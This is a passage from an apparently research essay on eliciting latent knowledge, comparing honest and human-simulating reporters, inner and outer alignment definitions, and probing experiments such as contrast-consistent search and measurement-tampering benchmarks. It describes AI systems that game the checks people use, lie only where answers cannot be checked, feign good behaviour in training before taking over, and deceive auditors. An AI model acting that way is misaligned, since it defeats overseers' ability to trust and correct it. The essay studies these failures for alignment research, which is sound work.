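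A penalty on computation time looks more promising. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to reason through a person's whole picture of the scene, while the translator can look up a conclusion the predictor has already reached. The lookup can also be slow, because in a predictor with 10¹³ variables, the fact that the diamond is gone may be spread across a great many of them. However, a human simulator does better the more it computes, and the translator can reuse the predictor's inference without repeating it. This helps the translator only if the training questions are hard enough to require that inference. Questions that the predictor can't answer either, such as what an encrypted message says, don't help distinguish the two reporters. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that some clever set of questions would give the translator enough of an advantage, and they thought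 this approach offered much more hope than their earlier ideas.

*Musings on the Speed Prior*, an essay written in reply, is more skeptical. If the penalty on time is heavy enough, the best reporter is a lookup table that stores the training answers and is useless otherwise. To prevent this, developers also have to penalize complexity, but then a sufficiently complicated translator loses more from its complexity than it gains from its speed. The essay also describes a model that predicts the motion of balls in a box. If the balls in the training data collide mostly with near neighbors, a model penalized for time will check only for those collisions, and its predictions will fail once the balls mix.

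Christiano and colleagues considered another penalty, based on a reporter's own computation plus all the computation that goes into the values it reads. It relies on the predictor computing what happens in the room before it computes what the camera will show. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer "no" once the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, so its penalty is larger.

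But a more careful thief might tamper with the camera first and take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the predictor has worked out the tampering, it can be certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the theft will happen. A reporter could save time by stopping as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond is safe or that people will think so, and here it would answer "yes" at once. If this shortcut ever saves time on the checkable questions without reducing accuracy, training may select it.

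Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose the vault normally has a 1% chance of stopping a thief and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera. Some plans have a harmless-looking feature, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory, and the predictor has learned that this raises the chance of tampering to 49%. With these plans, the camera shows a diamond about half the time. The direct translator reports a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance of a successful defense, and treats the two as independent. A person would find the two equally likely as explanations for the diamond, so the human simulator reports about 25% for each and almost never both together, although independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. People who noticed this pattern could penalize it.

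A bad reporter might learn which patterns people look for and adjust its answers. To do this, it has to know where people's expectations go wrong, but it may be able to work that out using a model only twice the size of a person's, even when the predictor is 10¹² times the size of a person's model. Cheating would then still take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from watertight.

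The Alignment Research Center's contest drew 197 proposals, and the center published counterexamples to all the main families of them. One family formalizes a common hope among machine-learning researchers, that a system honest early in training will stay honest because doing so takes only small changes. Developers would train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and penalize the change from one reporter to the next. This fails if a predictor starts to use a fundamentally different way of modeling the world alongside its old one, for example by tracking whole drifting objects in the Game of Life as well as single cells. The reporter then needs a second way to translate, even if the new way of modeling hardly affects the predictions yet. It may be simpler to add a human simulator for that part, and the reporter's honesty would then depend on which way of modeling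 the predictor had used.

These counterexamples show that nobody has found a penalty that works for every predictor we can coherently describe, not that a real neural network would become a human simulator. Experiments with current models give a more direct reason for caution. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for steering models on tasks that people cannot supervise, including training on easy cases in the hope that models will succeed on hard ones. None of the methods did reliably well on all three of the paper's challenges.

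### A correct reward and a different aim

According to the motivation claim, the policy may end up with the wrong aim even if the reward is correct, because several different aims can lead to the same high-scoring behavior in training.

Sam Marks's exchange with a commenter, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, illustrates the point. Marks had imagined extracting a predictor's knowledge of what people want and training an agent on it. He argued that because the resulting reward would come from the predictor's own model of the world, it should stay accurate in unfamiliar situations as long as that model still predicted people well.

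Shah accepted this but worried about the agent. Like the agent that missed the coin in the game CoinRun, an agent trained on a perfect description of human values could learn some other aim that happened to coincide with those values in training.

Marks replied that he hadn't fully appreciated this, and suggested that developers never stop training the agent, so they could correct its mistakes as they appeared. This remedy works in Christiano's low-stakes setting. Shah agreed that it would help a lot, but said it would not necessarily stop a policy that reasons "I'll behave well until the moment I strike". If the reward depends only on whether the outputs are good, such a policy scores perfectly until it takes over, and by then it is too late to retrain it.

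Shah's argument in the exchange is about the agent that developers train at the end, after someone has extracted the knowledge. It shows that solving ELK would not solve alignment. Marks conceded this, and Christiano and colleagues had acknowledged the same about their own plan. Showing that ELK is itself a problem of motivation requires the further premise that the model whose knowledge people want chooses its answers to serve some aim.

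Christiano and colleagues think ELK and deceptive alignment are closely related. In both, developers face an honest model and a dishonest one that have the same loss, and need a regularizer that favors the honest one. They expect techniques that solve ELK to be directly useful against deceptive alignment. They also suggest avoiding the dangerous agent altogether by searching for its knowledge, as in the cake example.

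Time penalties are an example. A deceptive model has to work out how to score well, and it also has to work out that scoring well is a good way to get what it is really after. *Musings on the Speed Prior* considers the argument that a penalty on computation would favor a model that skips this extra step, and finds three weaknesses in it:

- The faster, honest model may be more complicated, and it is hard to know whether the gain in speed would make up for that.
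- A deceptive model could store the conclusion that it should play along and look it up each time, which takes very little computation.
- A model that runs its own search for algorithms will tend to pick those that are quick to find, which are not necessarily those that are quick to run, and the essay considers such algorithms highly likely to be deceptive.

The parallel between ELK and deceptive alignment seems sound to the extent that, in both, the intended model and an unintended one can score equally well in training. But this is already the claim that ELK is a problem of generalization. It doesn't show that a reporter that answers falsely must be pursuing a goal.

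### Reporters without aims

A false answer probably needs no motive. Christiano and colleagues chose questions about the diamond and the camera partly because they concern objective facts about the outside world, rather than what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". In the Bayes-net example, neither the predictor nor the human simulator has an aim that one could correct.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* takes this further, addressing readers who think the human simulator wants to look good to people. It considers a model with no predictor attached, trained directly on questions that people can answer, with every label correct. This model is more likely to learn to work out the answer than to predict what people think. To predict people, it would have to reason as they do and also represent the result as somebody's opinion, which is a step it doesn't need. Whichever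 it learned, it would be no good at questions much harder than people can answer, because its training wouldn't have taught it to answer them.

The ELK setup includes a predictor because a model trained on sensor data can learn things that no person could have labeled. On this account, the human simulator is a reporter that works out answers for itself, much as a person would, when it should take them from the predictor. It therefore can't answer the hard questions, whatever its motivation. Developers should try to give it a different structure that connects its answers to the predictor's knowledge.

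This argument is persuasive about the simple case, but the essay also says that mistakes in the labels would push a model toward predicting people's opinions, and real labels contain mistakes. It says too that keeping an AI from aiming to look good is a difficult problem that ELK may still turn out to involve. And "lack of ability" is a slightly odd description of a reporter that has access to the predictor's whole internal state.

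The essay also shows why CoinRun is a poor analogy for the human simulator. The CoinRun agent kept its skill and used it to reach the wrong place, whereas a reporter that reasons for itself isn't competent at the hard questions, so it has no such skill to misdirect. Even if ELK isn't part of outer alignment, then, it isn't necessarily part of inner alignment, at least if inner alignment is about which objective a model pursues, because the reporter may not pursue one.

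### Predictors that plan

These objections all assume a predictor that only makes inferences, but a powerful predictor may do more. Christiano and colleagues tentatively divide the difficulty of ELK into ontology identification and learned optimization.

An ontology here is the set of concepts a person or machine uses to describe the world. In ontology identification, the predictor reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds somehow to people's own. The difficulty lies in finding that correspondence and doesn't involve the predictor's motives. Matching points in space to "in the robber's bag" is a very easy case. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy cases, where the predictor's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than ours and may not be anything we would recognize as concepts. They point out that researchers who look inside large language models find some structures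 they can recognize and many they can't.

Learned optimization is the case where training has produced a predictor that itself searches, learns or plans. Christiano and colleagues don't see a sharp boundary between this and ontology identification, and they distrust research that assumes one difficulty away to study the other. They couldn't say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved. They worked on it first because they expected any approach to learned optimizers to build on it. Christiano had come to ontology identification from what they call a more ominous case, in which training produces a capable agent with its own goals.

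A predictor can learn without having motives that affect the answers. Suppose it meets an unfamiliar scene and quickly trains a small special-purpose model to simulate the objects in it. This inner model also has latent knowledge, so the reporter must solve a small ELK problem of its own to extract it. The reporter could do this carefully, or it could more easily train an inner reporter to answer as a person would. If it aims only for a low training loss, it has no reason to choose the harder option. The human simulator problem then recurs in the inner reporter, for the same reason as before.

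Planning makes more of a difference. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with an inner model of the world and some working space, like a pen and paper. It uses the model to compare ways of using the working space and picks the one it expects to give the lowest loss. Suppose developers also train this system to answer questions. As long as it chooses its steps to get a low loss, it has a reason to answer correctly if people might grade the answer. But a capable enough system can probably tell whether a situation could have come up in training. A theft hidden behind a perfect photograph could not have appeared in training with a correct label. A system aiming for low loss therefore has no particular reason to tell the truth about it, and Christiano and colleagues think its behavior could well become pathological in such cases.

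A reporter that can translate the predictor's knowledge won't necessarily report it honestly. In one of their scenarios, Christiano and colleagues suppose that improved penalties force a bad reporter to learn this translation, which it then uses as one of several ways to score well. The reporter could tell developers what the predictor knows, but might leave things out when doing so scores better. They would still count this as progress, since developers might be able to extract the translator and discard the rest.

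Christiano and colleagues describe three early-stage approaches to learned optimizers. Developers could try to learn the inner model directly, in a form that people can use, without the planner around it. They could require each answer to come with a certificate, which is evidence that an honest method produced it, such as a demonstration that the answer came from the fastest function that does well on the checkable questions. Or they could leave the training objective as it is and hope that it makes the inner system honest too, but Christiano and colleagues doubt this would work for a system that plans. They thought that the best methods of 2021 might work in practice for ontology identification, but would almost certainly fail for large models that had learned to optimize.

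One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the model's answer would change if it judged that people could check it. The human simulator's answer would not, because its calculation doesn't include the chance of a check. Its answer may change once people have better evidence, but only because the evidence has changed. A planner might change its answer even if the evidence stayed the same. Researchers have trained models to conceal things on purpose, so this behavior can be studied directly.

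The generalization claim therefore holds for every kind of model that developers train only on answers they can check. That includes planners, because equal scores leave a planner's aims as undetermined as a reporter's method. The motivation claim holds only for models in which some goal-directed process influences what they report. It doesn't apply to a plain predictor whose reporter has learned to reason like a person, which is the case Christiano and his coauthors spent most of their effort on. But ELK also covers agents trained directly on rewards, so a method that works only for models without aims would solve just part of the problem.

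## The case that the answer depends on the definition

Rohin Shah gave a short quiz to a group of more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In it, an AI system writes pull requests, or proposed changes to a program's code. Human programmers review them and merge the useful ones, and the system gets a reward for each merge. The programmers never make a mistake during training. After deployment, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements. Shah asked whether this was a failure of outer alignment, a failure of inner alignment, or ambiguous, and most of the researchers said outer.

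He also told the story with one more detail. The system had noticed that it was in training, and it wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers while it planned to take over the world. Almost everyone called this version an inner failure. The two answers are inconsistent, because the longer story only adds information to the shorter one. If the longer story is clearly an inner failure, the shorter one must be either inner or ambiguous.

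Shah suspected that people call a failure outer if the story describes only the training process, and inner if it describes the model's reasoning. But most failures involve both a training process that produces a bad model and a bad model that reasons its way to a catastrophe, so they can't be sorted this way. The quiz is modest evidence because the group was small and its members quickly changed their minds once they discussed the question. One reader also replied that he had found the shorter story ambiguous but more likely outer, which is a consistent view.

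Shah concluded that the terms work better as names for parts of a plan than as labels for failures. Developers first decide what counts as good feedback, then build a process that gives it, which is roughly outer alignment. They also look for new situations in which the system would still act badly and fix those, which is roughly inner alignment. What outer alignment includes therefore depends on how developers define good feedback. If good feedback rewards a good output only when the system chose it for good reasons, developers have to inspect the system's thinking to give that feedback. Checking for deception, traditionally an inner problem, then becomes part of outer alignment. Shah remarked that people need to define good feedback in something like this way to think of ELK as outer alignment.

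His remark seems right about training the reporter but too strong about the vault. When the vault's score favors the plan with the photograph, we can tell the score is wrong from the bad outcome alone, without asking about the system's reasons. An honest reporter would help to correct it. But if developers train the reporter only on correct labels, every answer they reward is a good one, so they can object to the feedback only because of how the reporter reached the answer.

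### The rival definitions

The paper that introduced the term "inner alignment" defined it only for trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. Its first author, Evan Hubinger, described the definition this way on the podcast AXRP (2021). He has also written that the original definitions were precise but too narrow, and that people, himself included, had come to use the terms more broadly. The original definition of inner alignment does not cover a plain human simulator, because it runs no such search, but at least six broader definitions do.

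Shah distinguishes the ideal objective, which the designers have in mind, from the design objective, which they use to build the system, and the revealed objective, which best describes what the system does. Outer misalignment is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and inner misalignment is a gap between the design and revealed objectives. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo bases the distinction on behavior. When a trained policy competently does something undesirable in a new environment, without being retrained, the failure is outer if the original reward function gives that behavior a high reward and inner if it gives a low one.

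It may be unclear what reward the original function would give in the new environment. In Shah's quiz, the failure is inner if the design objective was how well a pull request implements the desired feature, but outer if it was the chance that a programmer merges the request, because the captives do merge the print statements. CoinRun avoids this difficulty because its reward is code that anyone can apply to a new level. One of Shah's readers also objected that a reward nobody gave during training had no effect on the model, so it is a strange basis for classifying what the model does.

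Hubinger's later definition of outer alignment concerns the models that perform best on an objective, regardless of which model training finds. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines it informally as the question of whether we would like a model that was trying to optimize the given loss or reward. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* calls an objective outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it, with perfect training and infinite data, are intent aligned, which roughly means that they are trying to do what we want. By infinite data, Hubinger means that the model has the lowest possible loss on every input it ever receives, including after deployment. Inner alignment, in the broad sense he has suggested, is then whether the model that training produces behaves well according to the objective.

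In *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?*, Jacob Hilton, another alignment researcher, treats outer alignment as a question of data quality. For reinforcement learning, he says, it means that some aligned policy gets a higher average reward than any unaligned policy. He compares the policies only on the training distribution, the range of situations from which training draws its examples.

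Shah also considers a definition based on the feedback that developers actually gave. A failure is outer if the feedback on the training data was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the model generalized poorly. Good feedback can mean rewarding good outputs and not bad ones, regardless of why the model chose them, or rewarding only good outputs that the model chose for the right reasons. Under the first meaning, both of Shah's stories are inner failures. Under the second, the longer story is an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded useful work that the system did in order to trick them, and the shorter one is ambiguous.

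These tests don't settle cases in which the feedback was slightly wrong and the model also generalized badly. Ngo therefore suggests classifying these failures by their main cause, as outer if it is incorrect training rewards and inner if it is inductive biases. To make this more precise, one could measure how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the failure. If correcting a few examples would have been enough, the failure is clearly outer. Shah objects that there is often no single root cause.

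Ngo mostly defines misalignment in terms of a policy's goals, which he takes to be its internal representations of features of outcomes that correlate strongly with how highly it values those outcomes. A policy is misaligned if the goals it has for their own sake correlate poorly with human preferences, and the failure is outer to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented it. Under this definition, a policy that has learned no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned.

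Finally, we can use Christiano's low-stakes setting to define outer alignment as whatever remains to be solved when the stakes are low. Shah points out that this definition can't classify real failures, because the real world is always high-stakes. We can still use it to classify a problem by asking whether the problem would remain if the stakes were low.

### One reporter under each definition

Every row below concerns the same reporter, which trained on 1,000 correctly labeled questions, became a human simulator, and gets 40 of the 100 uncheckable questions wrong.

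| Definition | Kind of failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between objectives | Outer or inner | It is outer if the design objective was to match the labels people would give, and inner if it was to match the truth. |
| Every optimal model is aligned | Outer or inner | The human simulator is optimal if people's labels define the loss on the 100 hard questions, but not if the truth does. |
| Higher average reward on the training distribution (Hilton's exact wording) | Outer | The direct translator only ties with the human simulator, and the definition requires it to win. |
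| Errors in the data favor an unaligned policy (Hilton's looser wording) | Not outer | The data contain no errors, and they don't put the human simulator ahead. |
| Feedback in training, judged by outcome | Inner | Every answer that earned a reward was correct, and the reporter then generalized badly. |
| Feedback in training, judged by reasons | Outer | Training rewarded correct answers that the reporter reached in the wrong way. |
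| Main cause | Inner, for now | No reward was incorrect, so inductive bias decided which reporter training produced. |
| Learned goals | Neither | A human simulator need not have any goals. |
| What remains in a low-stakes setting | Outer | Retraining doesn't provide correct labels for the hard questions, so the reporter keeps getting them wrong. |

The equal-score argument is about a tie, and Hilton's two wordings of the definition of outer alignment treat ties differently. He writes in his essay that we have solved outer alignment if the training data correctly favor aligned behavior, and that we have a problem if errors in the data cause training to prefer an unaligned policy. A tie fits neither description. Under the exact version, which he gave in reply to a question, the tie is an outer alignment failure because no aligned reporter gets a higher average reward than the human simulator.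 Hilton called the essay's wording an informal restatement of the definition, and he gave the exact version as an example of what the definition means for reinforcement learning.

A drawback of counting ties as outer failures is that it reclassifies standard examples of inner failure. In CoinRun, the textbook example, an agent that runs to the end of the level ties with one that seeks the coin, so the failure becomes an outer one. The same happens with a deceptive policy that behaves perfectly throughout training. The classification can also depend on very rare cases. If each coin is worth 1 and the designers move it in one level out of 1,000, the agent that seeks the coin averages 1 and the agent that runs to the end averages 0.999. The tie is now broken in favor of the right agent, so if training still produces the other one, the failure is inner, although the training has hardly changed.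 Critics of a similar definition objected that training can never include every dangerous situation, so in practice every failure would count as outer.

A few correct labels on hard questions would not easily break the tie between reporters, because a reporter that simulates someone better informed could also match those labels. A regularizer might break the tie, and if we count its penalty as part of the objective, finding one is part of outer alignment under Hilton's exact wording.

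The main-cause verdict holds only "for now" because it depends on what developers are able to reward. Today, as Ngo notes, rewards depend on what a policy does, but some speculative proposals would make them depend on its activations too. If these proposals work, more and more failures will look like failures to penalize the right activations, and will count as outer. The same human simulator could then be reclassified from an inner failure to an outer one. Ngo welcomes this because he thinks turning an inner failure into a more legible outer one is a step toward fixing it.

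The low-stakes verdict explains how Christiano could say he was working on roughly outer alignment while working on what looks like a generalization problem. Retraining doesn't solve that problem, and he thought that generalizing from questions people can evaluate to questions they can't was a core issue that nobody could cleanly separate from the rest of outer alignment.

### Whether to keep the terms

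Since different definitions give different answers, one might prefer to drop the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment". In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls them "useful intuitive handles" but says they don't divide the subject cleanly enough to make good research problems. He gives two examples of how they might have misled him. If he had assumed that models generalize correctly whenever the objective is good, he might not have thought clearly about questions whose answers can't be checked. If he had assumed that models try to get a low training loss, he might have relied on giving them an incentive to make very long-term predictions, an approach he considers basically a dead end.

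He told Daniel Filan in an interview that he prefers assumptions about the environment, such as that nothing in it can go badly wrong very fast. Assuming that the system will adopt its training objective amounts to assuming a magical ingredient, and researchers who do this will tend to find solutions that rely mostly on that assumption.

Still, a distinction can be useful even if it makes a poor research problem. Shah would avoid both terms but agrees that some cases are clear, such as CoinRun and CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent ran up points without finishing the race. Christiano doubts that the final solution will have an outer part and an inner part, but he told Filan that the problems obviously necessary for outer alignment are likely to be useful stepping stones. His low-stakes setting seems to be a more exact version of outer alignment, which suggests that the idea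 was worth making exact.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies brain-like AI, would apply the terms only to systems whose reward depends solely on their behavior. When such a system gets a reward, the failure is outer if it did the wrong thing and inner if it did the right thing for the wrong reasons. By these definitions both of Shah's stories are inner failures, since the programmers never rewarded a bad pull request. But Byrnes thinks that training an advanced system purely on its behavior is almost certainly a terrible plan. He would rather discuss rewards that also depend on what the system is thinking, and he argues that the two terms stop being meaningful for those. His objection applies to the plan for the vault, because a score that uses the reporter's answers depends on the predictor's internal state.

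Shah replied that the terms can still be used if good feedback means feedback that encourages the right behavior for the right reasons. A failure would then be outer if developers looked at the system's thinking during training and misjudged it, and inner if they judged it correctly every time but the system later thought differently in a new situation. This is a real difference, and developers would want to know which failure had happened. But this definition also turns the human simulator from an inner failure into an outer one, so others will misunderstand anyone who adopts it without saying so.

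Alex Turner objects to the plan behind the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment", which is to write a loss function that captures what people want, train a system on it, and get the system to care about nothing else. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*, he argues that finding such a function seems harder than the whole alignment problem, and that making a system care only about it may also be harder. A system that cares about evaluations of diamond-making doesn't care about diamonds, so it will look for plans that the evaluation overrates. Turner is 95% confident that such plans always exist.

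Turner also thinks the plan rests on a misunderstanding of what a loss function does. Training uses the loss to change a network a little at a time, and the loss doesn't have to resemble the intended result, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the final goal. As further support, he argues that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade is not maximizing the output of his brain's reward circuits, even though those circuits helped form the values he acts on.

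One of Turner's examples resembles the SmartVault. A developer watches an AI solve mazes through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever it properly reaches the gold coin at the end. The AI could earn the same reward by replacing the glass with a convincing display. But if training produces an AI that simply cares about gold coins, it has no reason to fool the developer, so the flaw in the reward does no harm. Turner wrote a reply on Hubinger's behalf, which Hubinger accepted as a reasonable account of his view. The reply grants that this outcome is possible, but argues that in practice developers would need more reward data to rule out an AI that wants silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception. They should therefore still worry about inputs that produce undeserved reward.

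The best answer to Turner is probably that outer alignment doesn't require a reward that can withstand every conceivable optimizer. A comment on *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* defines it relative to one AI system, whose reward has to lead to good enough outcomes if the system maximizes it as well as it can. ELK fits this definition well, because the overseers only need to know what that particular system knows. Christiano made a similar point in response to a draft of Turner's essay, saying that the reward only needs to track what people value closely enough that the system can't predict where the two differ.

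Even if reward works like a chisel, feedback can still be correct or incorrect. If developers reward the vault whenever a photograph hides a theft, training strengthens whatever computation led to the photograph, whether or not the system cares about reward. Turner agrees that, other things being equal, it is better to reward good behavior and penalize bad. But he is right that the terms presuppose one particular kind of plan, and Hubinger has conceded this. Hubinger thinks the biggest mistake in the terminology was to presume that the way to build an aligned model is to find an aligned loss function and then a model that optimizes for it.

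### Disagreements that survive a definition

One way to separate outer failures from inner ones is to judge the feedback in training by its outcomes. This is probably the easiest definition to apply, because it doesn't depend on motives or on rewards for situations that never came up. Under this definition, the vault that earns a high score for a photograph is an outer failure, and the reporter that becomes a human simulator after flawless training is an inner one. Making the reporter honest would be a problem of generalization, and using its answers to correct the vault's score would contribute to outer alignment.

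People could accept all of this and still disagree about how likely the human simulator is. In Turner's account of training, rewards for true answers might connect the model's representation of the world to what it says, even if developers can't judge every answer. The equal-score argument rules out neither this outcome nor the human simulator, so someone who wants a method that works for every possible predictor will be less reassured by Turner's account than someone who expects ordinary training to go well.

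They could also disagree about using a model's internal activations in training. One researcher might expect a penalty on activations to favor the direct translator. Another might expect the model to learn to satisfy the penalty while still simulating people, and might prefer to look at the activations only after training.

They could also disagree about whether false answers come from aims. Under the agreed definition, a planner that lies only where nobody can check and a human simulator with no aims are both inner failures. A technique that removed the planner's bad aims would not change the human simulator's answers.

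## Whether models answer honestly where nobody can check

Researchers have tested parts of both claims about the model. The equal-score argument matters less in practice if models trained on checkable questions usually answer uncheckable ones honestly. Motivation adds little to the problem if the same methods recover the truth whether or not a model has a reason to hide it.

Researchers need to know the truth to score an answer, so these experiments use questions that somebody can check. The researchers withhold the correct answers for the hard cases from the method they are testing, and use them only to score it. This imitates an owner who has no labels for those cases fairly well, but is less like the case of a model that knows things no person knows.

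### Consistency instead of labels

If human labels are part of the problem, one response is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Any representation of truth in a model's activations should have the same property, and Burns and colleagues expected few other features to share it.

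CCS takes a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and makes two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". It runs both through the model and records the activations. From each it subtracts the average for texts with the same ending, so that the last word alone no longer separates them. A probe then turns the activations into *p*⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and *p*⁻, the probability that the "No" text is. Training chooses the probe that minimizes the average, over all questions, of

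(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand term penalizes a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. Neither term uses the correct answer. If *p*⁺ is 0.9 and *p*⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas a probe that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

Across ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. (These averages leave out one of the six models, which had already been trained on most of the datasets.) In a smaller test that bears more directly on ELK, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA imitated the errors, and its accuracy fell from 80.4%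 to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so CCS could still find the right answers in the activations when the outputs had become less reliable.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. Any division of the questions into two groups gives such a probe, even a division by whether the question contains an even number of letters. If *h* is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, a probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has zero loss, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. This tie includes far more candidates than the one between the direct translator and the human simulator. The proof shows only that such probes exist, and a simple probe may be unable to compute most of these groupings, so the question is which probe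 training finds.

Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of movie reviews. They then tested CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. All three methods' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to chance. The simpler methods had learned to detect which word was added, as had a substantial number of the CCS probes, which differed from the other CCS probes only in their random starting values.

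In a more realistic version, the prompt included an expert called Alice's opinion, which was randomly set to positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another version, the prompt described Alice's general attitude but not her view of each text. On the texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion.

Alice doesn't think that a review is both positive and negative, so her opinions are as consistent as the truth. The beliefs of a person watching the vault's cameras would be just as consistent. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods that look for consistency to have similar trouble telling a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. Their result did depend on how prominent Alice's opinion was. With a model trained to follow instructions, they had to repeat her opinion several times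 to get an equally clear result.

### Probes trained where the model is truthful

Labels from cases where the model can be trusted might help break the tie. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was Bob. For sums, the mistake was to accept a total whose first digit was one too high. They used eight base models and 12 datasets to make 96 quirky models.

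They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. When the prompt names Alice, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe can fit the labels by tracking either one, but the two differ when the prompt names Bob. The experiment thus reproduces the tie in the equal-score argument on a small scale, with the model's output in place of a person's belief.

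Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. The best kind of probe scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained and tested on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87, and one trained to reproduce Bob's mistakes scored 0.53, so the best kind recovered 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89%.

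Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer that was almost as informative as the best one on the trusted questions, a rule that needs no labels from Bob. CCS did worse than probes trained on labels. It recovered 54% of the difference when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, even though the reason to use an unsupervised method is that it can learn from unlabeled questions.

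They also tried a method that only raises an alarm, which might be enough for the owner of the vault. It learns what the probes' readings across all layers normally look like on Alice's easy questions, then flags unusual readings. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

These results are encouraging for critics of the generalization claim, but the false answers were easy to separate from the true ones. Bob's mistake was one simple rule, added by light training to a model that could already answer the question. When Mallen and colleagues trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on, the best probe's share of the difference fell from 76% to 69% on the seven models they compared. A predictor's representation of what people would believe about a sophisticated theft might be much harder to distinguish from its representation of the theft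 itself.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the original story. One of its four datasets consists of short Python programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault that starts with a diamond in it. Three checks then report how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest object is, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". The checks are always right in the simple programs, which form the trusted set. In the untrusted set, a program may take the diamond, leave a rock of the same hardness, and alter the other two checks so that they still pass.

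The model learns to predict the results of the checks, as the SmartVault's predictor learned to predict what the camera would show. The developers get no correct labels for the untrusted programs. On the trusted set, "the diamond is there" and "all the checks pass" fit the data equally well, but only the first is the intended answer. Roger and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a vault that held its diamond above one that only appeared to.

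One of their methods trains a probe to recognize failed tampering from the model's activations. If one check passes and another fails, something has interfered with at least one of them. The hope is that successful tampering looks similar inside the model. Another method finds the direction in the activations that best separates programs whose checks all pass from the rest, removes it, and trains a probe on what is left.

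The results were uneven:

- **Diamonds:** four methods beat the simple baselines. (The paper's text and its summary table disagree about how close they came to a probe trained on the truth.)
- **Stories about an AI system that may deceive its auditors:** three probing methods beat the baselines but stayed far below the probe trained on the truth. Ordinary probes trained on the trusted stories did worse than chance.
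- **Properties of edited text:** two probing methods beat the baselines, again by less than the available margin.
- **Whether a program is correct:** the baselines did better than the more elaborate methods, and nothing closed much of the gap.

The ordinary probes on the stories are the clearest failure of generalization here. They fitted the trusted cases but ranked the successful frauds above the real successes. The results on correct programs are harder to interpret, because the models predicted even the checks poorly and may not have known the answers.

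### Harder tests of unsupervised elicitation

By 2025, researchers could apply these ideas to much more capable models. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a dataset and then trained it on its own labels. Their method looks for the set of labels *D* with the highest score

*U*(*D*) = α*P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*).

*P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. *I* counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked correct, and α sets the balance between *P* and *I*. The search starts from a handful of random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It repairs contradictions as it goes and usually keeps a change only if the score rises. The method doesn't read the model's activations.

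On tests of truthfulness and arithmetic, the method did as well as training on correct labels. On judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, it beat training on labels from crowdworkers. The most relevant test was identifying which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, while the method was right 80% of the time, the same as training on the true answers. Wen and colleagues had therefore elicited an ability that training on those annotators' labels could not have taught well. They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, it matched a version trained on Anthropic's usual human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

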